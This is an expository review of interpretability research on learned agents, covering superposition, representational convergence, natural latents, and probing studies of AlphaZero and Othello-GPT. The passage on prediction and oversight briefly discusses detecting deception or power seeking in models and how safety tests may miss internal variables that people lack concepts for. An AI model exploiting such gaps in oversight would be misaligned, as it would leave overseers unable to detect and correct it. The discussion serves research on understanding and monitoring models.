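# Interpreting the internal representations of learned agents when humans cannot readily parse them

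## What it means for a learned agent's internal code to be unreadable

A learned agent is a program that pursues goals, in a game, on a robot or at a computer, and that chooses actions using what it learned in training rather than rules a programmer wrote. Training gradually adjusts the numbers in the agent's neural network, called weights, so that its choices score better. When the agent runs, the network uses these weights to turn each input into lists of numbers that encode whatever the agent has computed about its situation and its next move. Researchers in the field of interpretability try to establish what these lists represent. Training favours lists that lead to good actions but does not require them to follow human concepts, and a person who prints one out usually sees only a column of decimals.

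### Inside the agent's loop

Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, describes an agent and the world as two halves of a loop. At each time step, the world is in some state s. The agent receives an observation o, which may reveal only part of s, and takes an action a, after which the world moves to a new state. The agent's policy is a rule that assigns a probability to each possible action, given its task and its history of observations and actions. In many agents, an encoder compresses this history into a latent state z, and the agent acts on z instead. Zhu warns against confusing z with s. The world's state s includes whatever is behind a closed door, for example, while z is constructed by the agent and can at best contain a guess about what is there. The two need not match one to one.

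The network computes in layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, forms weighted sums of them, usually applies a simple non-linear function to the results, and passes the new list on. The list at one layer and one moment is an activation, and each number in it belongs to one unit, or neuron. In a transformer, the design behind today's language models, the layers also share a running total called the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) treats this stream as a communication channel. Each layer reads from it and adds its own result, so at any depth the stream is the sum of the original input encoding and everything the earlier layers added. Other agents keep their memory in a recurrent state, a list that the network updates at every time step. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a common version with two parts,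 a deterministic one for memory and a random one for uncertainty.

The agent's outputs are much easier to name than the activations that lead to them. The policy output gives the probability of each move. The value output estimates future reward, which in chess amounts to the likely result. Some agents also contain a world model, a learned simulator that predicts what would follow from an action. When the simulator works on latent states, its rule for getting from one latent state z to the next is the agent's latent dynamics.

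MuZero, a game-playing program from DeepMind, shows how little such a simulator has to resemble the game. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) describes how the program converts the board or screen into a latent state, applies its latent dynamics to imagined moves, predicts a policy, a value and a reward for each imagined state, and searches over the results. Training corrects errors only in those three predictions, so the objective doesn't require the latent state to match the true state of the game or to contain enough information to redraw the board. Trained this way, MuZero matched the superhuman play in Go, chess and shogi of AlphaZero, an earlier program that was given the rules.

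An agent without a built-in simulator may hold the same knowledge anyway. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, proved this for agents that can reach a varied set of multi-step goals. Suppose an agent handles goals of up to n sub-goals in a row, and succeeds at least (1 − δ) times as often as the best possible agent. Then its policy alone determines each transition probability P of the environment, with an error of at most

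√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

For a transition that happens half the time, with n = 51 and δ = 0.1, the error in the inferred probability is at most about 0.105. The experimenter offers the agent either-or goals and infers probabilities from its choices. The result is therefore about behaviour, in an environment whose states the experimenter can already observe and list. It does not establish where in the activations the knowledge sits, or in what form.

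### Features as directions

The most common account of how networks represent features is the linear representation hypothesis. It treats an activation as a point in a space with one axis per unit of the network. Each feature, or individual thing the network represents, corresponds to a direction in that space, and the point's distance along that direction gives the feature's strength. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, write the whole activation as a sum, x₁W₁ + x₂W₂ + …, where each W is a feature's direction and each x its strength. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, distinguish a strong form, that all features are directions, from a weak form, that some are. The strong form has counterexamples, such as language models that arrange the days of the week in a circle. The weak form is nearly impossible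 to refute, since failing to find a direction for one feature in one model doesn't rule out directions for other features or in other models. The hypothesis serves best as a working assumption, and a method that relies on it may miss features that are represented in other ways.

A space of m dimensions has only m mutually perpendicular directions, but exponentially many that are almost perpendicular. Superposition uses these almost perpendicular directions to store more features than there are dimensions. This causes interference, where one active feature looks like faint activity in others. The interference stays small as long as few features are active at once. Elhage and colleagues trained a tiny network to fit five features into two dimensions. When all the features were often active, the network kept the two most important and dropped the rest. At 80% sparsity it stored four, as two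 pairs pointing in opposite directions, and at 90% it stored all five as a pentagon. *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) uses the same toy model to distinguish partial from full representation. Once the network stores more features than its width m, they must overlap, but it may still represent only some of the n available features. Interference also occurs in a small transformer trained on text. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* reports that the largest direct connection from the fragment "IN" to an output is to "utions". That continuation never follows "IN" in the training text, so the connection reflects interference rather than something the network learned about spelling.

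### A key, a door and two units

Suppose an agent in a simple game tracks whether it has the key (k = 1 or 0) and whether the door is open (d = 1 or 0). Its latent state has two units. After training, unit 1 holds (k − d)/√2 and unit 2 holds (k + d)/√2, so each unit mixes the two facts instead of storing one of them.

| Situation | k | d | Unit 1 | Unit 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No key, door shut | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
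| Key, door shut | 1 | 0 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| No key, door open | 0 | 1 | −0.71 | 0.71 |
| Key, door open | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1.41 |

Unit 1 is 0 both when the agent has no key and the door is shut and when it has the key and the door is open. Unit 2 has the same value when the agent has the key but the door is shut as when the door is open but the agent has no key. Neither unit alone represents either fact. Yet the four situations give four different pairs of numbers, so both facts can be recovered, with k = (unit 1 + unit 2)/√2 and d = (unit 2 − unit 1)/√2. The next layer of the network can do these sums with its ordinary weights, so the scrambling doesn't make the facts harder for the agent to use. Geometrically, the two units hold the two facts rotated by 45 degrees.

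Elhage and colleagues point out that one could rotate a transformer's residual stream, along with every matrix that interacts with it, without changing the model's behavior. In theory, then, individual coordinates of the stream have no special significance, but in practice they have some. *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* tentatively attributes this to Adam, a widely used training algorithm that rescales each dimension separately. A single coordinate can therefore be worth examining, but researchers shouldn't expect it to have one clear meaning.

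### Four ways to be unreadable

The key-and-door agent is a mild case because its code represents familiar content in unfamiliar coordinates, and becomes readable once someone finds the right rotation. Something similar happened with a network trained on records of the board game Othello. Lee and colleagues review an experiment in which Nanda and colleagues fitted probes, small models that predict a human-labelled property from activations, to tell black discs from white. These probes were 62–75% accurate, while probes that sorted the same discs into "mine" and "yours" were 99% accurate. The network already represented the board, but the first set of labels didn't match how it did so.

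Other codes consist of familiar parts in unfamiliar combinations. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023) extracted concepts from AlphaZero's chess network and found that many combine known chess ideas in ways that depart from human principles. In one position, most players would press on with a rook capture on the kingside, but AlphaZero moves its queen back to c1 to regroup on the queenside. A club player can name every element of that plan but would probably not think to combine them in that position.

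A harder possibility is that an agent uses a distinction for which people have no adequate concept. Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues (2026), in *Xeno-Interpretability*, imagine an internal feature that responds to a deceptive promise, a deceptive cadence in music, an exception that changes the meaning of a legal rule, and a late branch that changes a program's result. "Violated expectation" comes close to describing it, but the model might be using a narrower relation that nobody has a word for. The example is hypothetical but not outlandish, since some networks learn from instruments that divide up the physical world differently from any human sense. An electronic nose, for example, registers a chemical as the joint response of an array of gas sensors. Elhage and colleagues had already allowed for such features in 2022, when they remarked that AlphaFold, which predicts how proteins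 fold, might discover a chemical structure that people would not initially understand. Their wording leaves open that people could come to understand it later. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, also start from the premise that human and machine concepts differ. They respond by coining new words, which presumes that people can learn what the words mean.

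Finally, a computation may have no compact description. Even if every part had a name, the explanation would be too long to hold in mind. *What does it mean to understand a neural network?* (2019) gives the example of Go, where no one knows a short way to express how good a position is, and a network that plays well reflects the complexity of the game. *The Limits of AI Explainability* (2025) proves a limit of this sort, defining complexity as the length of the shortest program that computes something. If an explanation is simpler than the model by more than a fixed constant, the two must differ on at least one input. If they agreed everywhere, the explanation would itself be a program for the model, and the model would be less complex than assumed. The theorem guarantees only one disagreement, which may be on an input that never comes up, so a short explanation of a complex model can still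 be useful even though it can't be perfect.

When an activation makes no sense, an interpreter usually cannot tell at first whether understanding it requires a rotation, a new concept or a much longer explanation.

### What the model uses and what people can interpret

Pierucci and colleagues offer a notation that helps distinguish the cases. M is the set of distinctions that a model represents and uses, and H is the part of M that people can adequately relate to concepts they have. The remainder, M \ H, contains the unnamed distinctions, which the paper calls "xeno-representations".

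A network with N possible internal states allows 2ᴺ ways of splitting those states into two groups. The key-and-door agent has four states and therefore sixteen splits, one of which is "exactly one of the two facts holds". The agent "uses" that split, as the definition of M requires, only if something it computes later depends on it. Pierucci and colleagues accordingly require that an internal structure track some regularity across contexts and play a reproducible part in the computation. The number of possible splits in a large network therefore does not indicate the size of the remainder, which only experiments on trained models can settle.

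Schut and colleagues use the same letters differently. Their H is everything humans know and their M is everything the machine knows. The two sets overlap, and each contains knowledge the other lacks. They count new connections between old ideas as machine-only knowledge, so AlphaZero's queen retreat belongs to the remainder, the part of M outside H. For Pierucci and colleagues, a new combination of intelligible parts, such as a mermaid, is still intelligible, so the retreat would presumably fall inside H. Two researchers could therefore agree on every fact about the network and still disagree about whether the remainder is empty. The boundary also depends on who is interpreting, because a trained chess player can relate more of AlphaZero's code to familiar ideas than a novice can.

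Identifying an internal structure is different from interpreting it semantically. Identification means being able to locate the structure, measure it and alter it with reliable effects. Semantic interpretation means saying in human concepts what the structure stands for. Suppose a researcher who has never seen the key-and-door game finds that the sum of the two units jumps at certain moments, and that raising it artificially sends the agent to the door. The researcher has identified the structure without knowing that the game contains a key. Philosophers distinguish the vehicle, the thing in the network that does the representing, from the content, the thing in the world that it represents. The essay *What the hell is a representation, anyway?* recommends these terms to interpretability researchers, who often use "feature" for both. This makes it easy for them to assume they know the content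 once they have found the vehicle.

Inferring a concept from what a unit responds to is risky even when the concept looks obvious. *Methods for identifying emergent concepts in deep neural networks* (Räz, 2023) discusses an image classifier that apparently acquired the concept "airplane" while learning to recognise airfields and hangars. The evidence is that a unit responds to the regions of pictures where planes are. But those regions also contain a shiny tube with horizontal bars, and the network may be responding to that. More pictures can't settle the question as long as planes and tubes appear together in them, so a label that fits every example examined can still be wrong about the next one.

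### Prediction, oversight and new knowledge

How much this matters depends on the interpreter's goal. A researcher who can identify the relevant parts of an agent's latent state, and the rule by which they change, may be able to predict the agent's behaviour without naming those parts. The way to judge such predictions is to test them on situations that were not used to develop them. Richens and colleagues list predicting an agent's behaviour in safety-critical settings among the benefits of access to its world model.

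In 2021, Elhage and colleagues gave a practical reason for interpreting transformers, which was that developers and users were still discovering capabilities, some of them harmful, years after a large model's training. Oversight requires recognising that something is wrong as well as predicting that it will happen, so the findings must connect with categories people care about, such as deception or power seeking. Pierucci and colleagues object that safety tests cover only the categories people can specify, and that the internal variables behind an act that looks deceptive to us may not correspond to those categories. Rare failures also matter more for oversight than for ordinary prediction, because an explanation that matches the model on all but a few inputs may not help if one of those inputs leads to the dangerous act.

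People who want to gain new knowledge from an agent judge an interpretation by whether someone can learn from it. Schut and colleagues showed four top grandmasters examples of AlphaZero's concepts, and afterwards the players found its moves more often than before. A concept can pass this test while leaving out most of what AlphaZero computes, but it fails if no player can learn from it, even if someone has located its direction perfectly.

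## How much of the code to expect people to recognise

Before choosing methods, an interpreter has to guess how much of an agent's code will match concepts people already have, or, in the notation of Pierucci and colleagues, how much of M lies inside H. If nearly all of the code matches, it makes sense to start by listing human concepts and testing for each one. If only a small part does, such tests will miss most of what the agent computes, and it makes more sense to look for structure first and interpret it later. Nobody has measured the proportion in a large network, so the guess has to rest on theory, similarities between networks, and a few small networks that researchers can inspect completely.

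### Are networks converging?

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung et al., 2024) makes the most ambitious case for a recognisable code. It claims that networks trained on different data for different purposes are converging on a shared statistical model of reality, because pictures and sentences are both partial records of the same world. Brains also have to extract structure from what they sense, so the hypothesis gives some reason to expect the networks' representations to overlap with human concepts too.

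Huh and colleagues propose three pressures toward convergence. Each extra task rules out some representations, so fewer of them suit a network that performs many tasks. Larger networks are more likely to be able to express the best representation, if one exists. Deep networks also tend toward simple solutions, which narrows the range further.

In an idealised case, they derive what the shared representation would be. A network learns to distinguish pairs of observations that occur close together in time from pairs drawn at random. At the optimum, the similarity of its activations for observations a and b (their inner product) equals

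log [ P(a, b) / (P(a) P(b)) ] + a constant,

where P(a, b) is the probability that the two occur together. This depends only on how often things co-occur, so a network trained on pictures and one trained on words would end up with the same geometry. The derivation assumes that pictures and words carry identical information about the world. They don't, as Huh and colleagues concede, since no picture conveys "I believe in the freedom of speech".

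A test of the idea on real networks used Wikipedia images with their captions. For each pair, it counted how many neighbours were shared between the nearest other images in a vision model's activations and the nearest other captions in a language model's. The overlap with vision models was higher for better language models, but it reached only 0.16 out of a possible 1. Chance alone would give about 0.01 with ten neighbours among 1,024 pairs, so the agreement is real, but even at the highest overlap more than eight in ten neighbours differed.

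In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) found that common similarity scores rise with network size even when two networks share nothing. Many scores have a positive baseline that grows with the width of the activations relative to the number of test inputs. Researchers also tend to report the best match among all pairs of layers, which gives deeper networks more opportunities for a chance match. To correct for both, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the pairing of images and captions, recomputed the scores, and counted only the similarity above the shuffled scores.

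Gröger and colleagues applied this correction to 204 pairs of vision and language models. One popular score, centered kernel alignment, compares all pairwise similarities at once. Its correlation with language-model ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45 after the correction, while the correlation for neighbour overlap stayed near 0.85. They therefore proposed an "Aristotelian" hypothesis that networks converge on which inputs are neighbours but not on the distances between them. They see this as a refinement of the Platonic hypothesis, because networks with the same overall geometry would also have the same neighbours.

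The correction may go too far. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, showed that calibrating the best match over layers can itself remove a trend, because the chance level of that maximum grows with the number of dimensions the activations effectively use. For the LLaMA-1 family of language models, calibration changed the correlation with model size from 0.68 to −0.85. The trend kept its sign when they compared fixed layers, either at mid depth or at the end. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) adds that the two kinds of score differ in what they compare as well as in scale, so the contrast is not purely one of local against global structure. Agreement about neighbours is better established than convergence of the whole geometry, which remains an open question.

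Almost all of this evidence comes from models of images and text. Huh and colleagues had not seen the same convergence in robotics. *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026) describes convergence as largely unexplored in networks that learn how actions change a state, the case that matters most for agents.

### Why agreement between networks doesn't make them readable

Even if the Platonic hypothesis were entirely true, the key-and-door agent's code could still look like noise. Imagine a second agent that stores the key in one unit and the door in the other. Its activations are a rotation of the first agent's, and rotation doesn't change distances, so the two would get a perfect similarity score. A person could easily read the second agent's code but would still see only mixed units in the first.

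Finding the right rotation would solve that problem, but Pierucci and colleagues point out that even then, two networks might converge on a distinction for which no person has a concept. Similarity scores can't rule this out, because they measure whether two networks group inputs alike, not what the grouping is about. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) makes the corresponding philosophical objection that without a criterion for what fixes a representation's content, spurious correlation could be mistaken for representation under the Platonic hypothesis. According to *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026), even researchers who find the evidence for convergence overwhelming disagree about what the networks are converging to.

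Convergence would still save work. If someone managed to interpret one network, the shared structure would help carry the interpretation over to the next.

### Variables that must translate

In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) ask when two minds with different internal variables can be sure of translating between those variables. Their agents, Alice and Bob, make the same predictions about two observable things, X₁ and X₂. Each agent explains the connection between X₁ and X₂ with a latent variable, which is inferred rather than observed. Once the latent is known, X₁ must give no further information about X₂, a condition Wentworth and Lorell call mediation.

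Alice's latent is "natural" if it also satisfies redundancy, meaning that X₁ and X₂ each determine it on their own. Alice's latent is then guaranteed to be a function of Bob's, whatever latent Bob uses. This is because Bob's latent must capture everything X₁ and X₂ have in common, which includes Alice's latent, since it can be worked out from either one. No weaker condition gives the same guarantee, because Bob could use X₁ or X₂ itself as his latent, and Alice's latent is a function of each only if it is redundant.

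Temperature is the standard example. Measuring any moderately large chunk of a gas at equilibrium is enough to determine the temperature, and once the temperature is known, the details of one chunk are almost no help in predicting those of a distant one. Any agent that fully explains how the chunks are related must therefore represent something from which the temperature can be derived, even if it has no word for temperature.

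The theorem still applies when its conditions hold only approximately. In one example, Carol flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, notes whether heads or tails came up more often, and then flips it another 1,000 times. The second batch leaves only 0.058 bits of uncertainty, on average, about the majority in the first. The theorem then guarantees that the coin's bias determines that majority to within about 0.12 bits.

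Natural latents don't always exist. Suppose two switches are each on half the time and match nine times in ten. All four combinations occur, so the only quantity you can work out exactly from either switch alone is a constant. A constant can't explain why the switches usually match, so the theorem gives no exact translation here.

It also assumes that Alice and Bob make the same predictions. An agent that plays better than any human probably also predicts the course of a game better, so the assumption is likely to fail for the knowledge people most want to extract. The function in the theorem may also be very complicated. Wentworth and Lorell say that the agents would still have to work out which words refer to which latents. For an interpreter, the theorem gives much more reason for optimism about stable, widely observable quantities, such as temperature or the position of an object, than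 about an agent's private shortcuts.

### What training on human text contributes

Language models learn from text that people wrote using human concepts. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction*, tested how much of the structure of those concepts carries over to a model. They gave descriptions such as "Earth's natural satellite" to LLaMA3-70B, asked for the matching word, and took the activation behind its answer as the model's version of the concept. They used these activations to predict how people rate things on 52 scales, such as the speed of animals. The predictions' correlation with human ratings was above 0.5 on 48 of the scales, and the median was 0.82.

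The match was weaker when people judged pictures. The model agreed with people on which of three objects was the odd one out 52% of the time, against a ceiling of 68% set by how far people agree with one another. It did worst when people's choices depended on colour or texture. *Analyze the Neurons, not the Embeddings* (Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues, 2025) also reports a close match with human judgements, including hierarchies such as "animal" and "dog", using neurons selected for particular concepts.

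These experiments show that many human concepts have counterparts in the model, but they don't show how much else the model represents. Paris and Finn (2026), in *A Low-Rank Space Captures Linear Alignment Between LLM and Human Neural Activity*, compared language models with the brain activity of people listening to speech. They found that a small set of directions in the models' activations accounts for the match, and that these aren't the directions along which the activations vary most. A model can therefore match brain activity well without being mostly human-like, although brain recordings are coarse, so the other directions may well carry things people would understand.

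Pierucci and colleagues accept that training on human text should produce a large overlap, but they have doubts about the intermediate steps. Training rewards any distinction that helps predict the next word, whether or not the people who wrote the text had it in mind.

### Counting possible distinctions

Pierucci and colleagues also offer a mathematical argument that internal distinctions outrun human descriptions:

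1. A description is a finite string of symbols. One can list all such strings, shortest first and alphabetically within each length, so they are countable, meaning that each gets its own whole number.
2. Each description picks out at most one property of the network's internal states. The properties that people can describe are therefore countable as well.
3. A property amounts to a set of states, namely those that have it. If there are infinitely many states, no list can include every such set. Given any list, choose an endless sequence of different states and build a new set that contains the nth state exactly when the nth set on the list does not. The new set differs from every set on the list.
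4. Some properties of the internal states therefore have no finite description.

The argument is valid, but like the count of 2ᴺ splits, it concerns possible properties rather than the ones a trained network uses. It applies equally to a mercury thermometer if the column's height can take infinitely many values, and nobody finds thermometers alien. A real network computes with a finite program and a finite list of weights, so every distinction it draws has a finite description. "The states in which this unit exceeds 0.5" is one such description, even if nobody knows what the unit stands for.

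Real networks also store numbers with limited precision, so they have finitely many states, and in principle any property can be described by listing the states that have it. Pierucci and colleagues therefore restate the argument for real networks in terms of description length. Ten units with 16 bits each have 2¹⁶⁰ possible states, and specifying an arbitrary property takes about 2¹⁶⁰ bits, one for each state. A network with a billion 16-bit weights takes up only 16 billion bits, or about 2³⁴, and describing any property it computes takes little more than that. The properties a network computes are thus far simpler than arbitrary ones, though 16 billion bits is still far more than a person could take in. The counting argument therefore gives reason to worry that explanations will be long, but no reason to think that networks use concepts people lack.

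### The same picture from two different networks

*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) gives a more concrete reason for pessimism. It examines tiny networks that each draw a single image. Each network receives a pixel's coordinates and distance from the centre, and outputs the pixel's colour. Running the network on every pixel shows everything it can do, and each internal unit can also be displayed as an image.

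One of these networks, which generates an image of a skull, came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred images by choosing which ones would be the parents of the next generation. Kumar and colleagues trained a second network with the same layout, starting from random weights, to reproduce the skull by gradient descent, the standard training method, and the two images look identical.

The networks are very different inside. In the evolved one, left-right symmetry appears in an early layer and persists, and separate units correspond to features such as the eyes and mouth. Changing a single weight can alter the height of the mouth or make the skull wink. In the trained copy, the two sides don't become symmetric until the final layer, and changing a weight distorts the picture in ways that have no obvious meaning. Kumar and colleagues call the copy's code a fractured entangled representation.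 It is fractured because a single idea, such as symmetry, is split into disconnected pieces, and entangled because features that should be independent affect one another.

The trained network might only need a rotation, like the key-and-door agent. Kumar and colleagues think this is unlikely, because the disorder remained when they looked at the network's activations along different axes and when they changed its weights in random directions, a test that doesn't depend on the choice of axes. The evolved skull still varied in meaningful ways under the same treatment.

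The experiment shows that identical behaviour can come from very different codes, but it is weaker evidence about large agents. Each network draws only one picture, and the Platonic hypothesis predicts little convergence on such narrow tasks. Kumar and colleagues allow that training on many skull images might lead a network to learn symmetry. People also chose the legible network's ancestors by eye, and people like symmetry, so its readability may owe as much to human selection as to evolution.

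For large models, the evidence is mostly behavioural. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, correctly added three pencils, two pens and four erasers in three trials out of three, but gave ten as the total of three chickens, two ducks and four geese every time. Kumar and colleagues infer that it used separate procedures for the same sum. GPT-4 no longer makes this mistake, but they point out that it may have unified the procedures or just learned more cases. If large networks are fractured, interpreters may recognise every fragment but still face too many of them. The obstacle would then be the length of the explanation, which would need no new concepts.

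### What the search has been able to find

Networks may use distinctions that people lack, yet interpreters keep finding familiar ones. Pierucci and colleagues compare this to the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why we see no sign of aliens in such a large universe, and attribute it to biased methods. A probe needs human labels, and researchers who look for a direction by contrasting two sets of examples must first choose the contrast. Even when a method starts without labels, researchers usually credit it for the results that someone can name. The published findings are therefore a sample drawn mainly from H, and we can infer little from them about the size of M.

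This weakens an argument for optimism but doesn't support pessimism, since a biased search would find familiar concepts whether or not unfamiliar ones existed. Other evidence suggests that some unfamiliar concepts do exist. *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (Freiesleben, 2023) reviews work on image classifiers that rely on predictive textures people don't use, and concludes that networks probably learn both human and non-human concepts. It counts a concept as human if at least one person uses it and can communicate effectively about it, so the set of human concepts can change, as it did when people acquired the concept of a smartphone. A fairer count would select internal structures by their stability and effects, as Pierucci and colleagues propose, and only then ask how many of them people can explain.

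### Adjusting the estimate for a particular agent

Training on human text should raise the estimate considerably, especially for everyday objects and the properties people write about. It should raise it less for colour and texture, where Xu and colleagues found the largest gaps. Training on a wide range of tasks should raise it a little, if Huh and colleagues are right that few representations work for many tasks at once. They exempt special-purpose systems, which can succeed with shortcuts that have little to do with the rest of reality.

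People should expect to recognise less of the code when an agent learns by playing against itself (self-play). It has no human examples to steer it toward human categories, and it keeps whatever helps it win. But people designed the game, and the chess concepts that Schut and colleagues extracted from AlphaZero were often new combinations of known ideas. An interpreter of a chess agent should therefore expect to recognise many of the parts but be less confident of recognising the plans they form.

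How much people will recognise also depends on the kind of concept. *Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?* argues that advanced systems will probably keep something close to our concepts of dogs and chairs, because there may be no better way to pick out dogs than by the features people use. It predicts larger differences in theoretical physics and mathematics, where people keep replacing their own concepts, and in concepts invented for a particular purpose, like those of a game. This is an argument rather than a measurement, but it is a reason to estimate separately how much people will recognise in each part of an agent. A robot trained partly on text might represent a cup in a familiar way but the forces in its grip in an unfamiliar one.

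We should expect people to recognise less of the code that depends on non-human senses. But unfamiliar inputs don't always lead to an unfamiliar code. Pierucci and colleagues describe a network that learned a map of odours from molecular structure, and the map predicted receptor, neural and behavioural responses in distantly related animals. The network had evidently found something that biology also uses. It may still be hard to put into words, since the ease with which people can name smells varies sharply from one language to another.

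## Testing for concepts people already have

Researchers who expect some of an agent's internal representations to match human concepts can test for each concept with a probe, like those that found "mine" and "yours" in the Othello network. Probes are easy to fit, but their scores are harder to interpret.

### How to fit a probe

Suppose the concept is "the agent has the key". The procedure is roughly as follows:

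1. Write down a rule that decides when the concept applies. For the key, the game's own program can do this. For "the king is safe", somebody has to make a judgement.
2. Run the agent through many situations, record its activations and label each one. If the agent only ever holds the key in the last room, a probe for the key may really be detecting the room, so the examples should break up such coincidences.
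3. Choose a layer, or repeat the test at every layer, because a concept may appear halfway through the network and be gone by the end.
4. Fit the probe. A linear probe multiplies each number in the activation by a weight, adds up the results and answers "yes" if the total passes a threshold. A non-linear probe is usually a small neural network.
5. Test it on examples it hasn't seen, first from the same source and then from a different one, such as levels by another designer.
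6. Run controls, for example by fitting the same probe to meaningless labels, to an untrained copy of the network, or to the raw input.

A linear probe can undo a rotation. In the key-and-door agent, it finds the key perfectly by giving both units a weight of 0.71.

A linear probe can't find every concept, though, such as "exactly one of the two facts holds". If you plot the two units against each other, the four situations form a square, and the two that fit this concept are at opposite corners. No straight line separates them from the other two, so a linear probe gets at most three of the four right. A non-linear probe can get all four by checking whether unit 1 is far from zero. But the agent may never have combined the two facts, in which case the probe combined them itself.

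### Controls

In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed a way to measure how much a probe can learn by itself. They probed ELMo, a 2018 language model, for parts of speech such as noun and verb. For comparison, they created a control task by giving each word in the vocabulary a random tag that stayed the same wherever the word occurred. A probe can predict these tags only by recognising each word and memorising its tag. Hewitt and Liang define a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real labels minus its accuracy on the random ones.

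Suppose a flexible probe scores 92% on real labels and 85% on random ones, while a linear probe scores 88% and 55%. The flexible probe's selectivity is 7 points and the linear probe's is 33. The linear probe is better evidence that the network represents the concept, despite its lower score, because the flexible probe did nearly as well on random labels. Actual results for ELMo were similar. A linear probe scored 97.2% on parts of speech and 71.2% on random tags, while a small neural network scored 97.3% and 92.8%. Cutting that network's hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 raised its selectivity from 4.5 to 16.6 points and lowered its accuracy by only 0.1 points.

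Low selectivity doesn't prove that the probe learned the task itself instead of reading the answer from the network. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions whether success on random labels is due to the probe alone. Its method scored 74% on random tags, by that measure the least selective of the probes compared, but another test in the paper suggested the opposite. A word's random tag depends only on the word, so a network that represents the word's identity already supplies most of what the probe needs.

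The best control also depends on which shortcut a probe could take. The probes in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) predicted which internal states from a model's step-by-step reasoning would work when copied into another run. Early states worked more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting how far along the reasoning was. One control therefore shuffled the labels only among states at the same position, and all 50 main probes beat it.

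It also helps to ask how well one could do without the network. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, compares each probe with a floor, the score that a simple description of the input already achieves, and a ceiling, the best score the full input allows. The useful number is then

(probe − floor) / (ceiling − floor),

the share of the available improvement that the probe achieves. Garg applied this to published probes that predict the location of named places from the activations of Llama-2, a language model. The scores are r², the fraction of variation a prediction accounts for, where 0 is no better than always guessing the average and 1 is perfect. For places in New York City, the spelling of the name alone gives an r² of 0.33, since many names contain a borough or a number. The published probes scored 0.22 on the smaller model and 0.36 on the larger, so they are no evidence of a city map.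 For places worldwide, the spelling gives 0.61 and the probes reached 0.88 and 0.91, which is much better evidence that the model knows some geography.

### Human chess concepts in AlphaZero

An agent that learns by self-play is a harder test, because nobody has shown it human concepts. In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021) took many of their labels from Stockfish 8, a conventional chess engine whose programmers had written formulas for concepts such as mobility, king safety and threats. They added 116 custom concepts, such as whether a position contains a fork. They fitted linear probes to each of the 20 main layers of AlphaZero's network at many points during a million training steps, using positions from 100,000 archived human games. As controls, they fitted probes to the raw board input and to random targets.

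Probes predicted Stockfish's overall score for a position surprisingly well. They did very poorly early in training and began to improve substantially only after 16,000 steps, but from 64,000 steps onward they reached an r² above 0.75 after ten layers. Probe accuracy for many other concepts started to rise at around 32,000 steps, when AlphaZero's opening play was also changing quickly, and a second training run gave similar results. Probes could also detect whether the opponent was threatening checkmate, so the network seems to calculate at least one move ahead before AlphaZero's separate search procedure begins.

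Even the best probes for the number of pawns on the same colour squares as a bishop were inaccurate, and accuracy for a few concepts stayed near zero throughout. For others, including Stockfish's measure of threats, accuracy peaked in an early layer of the trained network and then fell sharply. McGrath and colleagues suggest that the later layers either discard this information after using it or store it in a non-linear form.

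The probe's largest errors included 12 positions where it rated White's chances higher than Stockfish did, and in all of them White could take Black's queen. Stockfish's formula can ignore half-finished exchanges because its search plays them out, while AlphaZero's network has to allow for them. The network had apparently learned something close to Stockfish's evaluation, with a difference that fits how each program searches.

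This is good evidence that an agent can arrive at recognisable concepts without human examples, but weaker evidence that it has learned any particular concept. As McGrath and colleagues point out, there is no r² value above which a concept is definitely present, and the network may be tracking something correlated with it. The probes also could not find concepts missing from the list, which Schut and colleagues later looked for by other means.

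### Asking the wrong question about Othello

In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small transformer, Othello-GPT, on 20 million random but legal games of Othello. Each game was a list of squares, such as "D3, E3". The network never saw a board or the rules, and was trained only to predict the next move. Its top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time. To rule out memorisation, Li and colleagues trained another copy without any games that began with C5, one of the four possible openings. On test games that included that opening, this copy's top prediction was still illegal only 0.02% of the time.

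Li and colleagues then used probes to look for the board. Linear probes that sorted squares into black, white and empty were wrong at least 20% of the time, not much better than their 27% error on an untrained network. Non-linear probes reduced the error to 1.7%, so Li and colleagues concluded that the network represented the board non-linearly. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the probe itself might have computed the board. It is somewhat reassuring that non-linear probes were still wrong about a quarter of the time on the untrained network.

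Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) found a simpler explanation in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*. Their linear probes were almost perfectly accurate when they labelled each disc "mine" or "yours", depending on whether it belonged to the player about to move. Editing the activations along the probes' directions also changed the network's predicted moves to suit the edited board, which would be hard to explain if only the probe represented the board.

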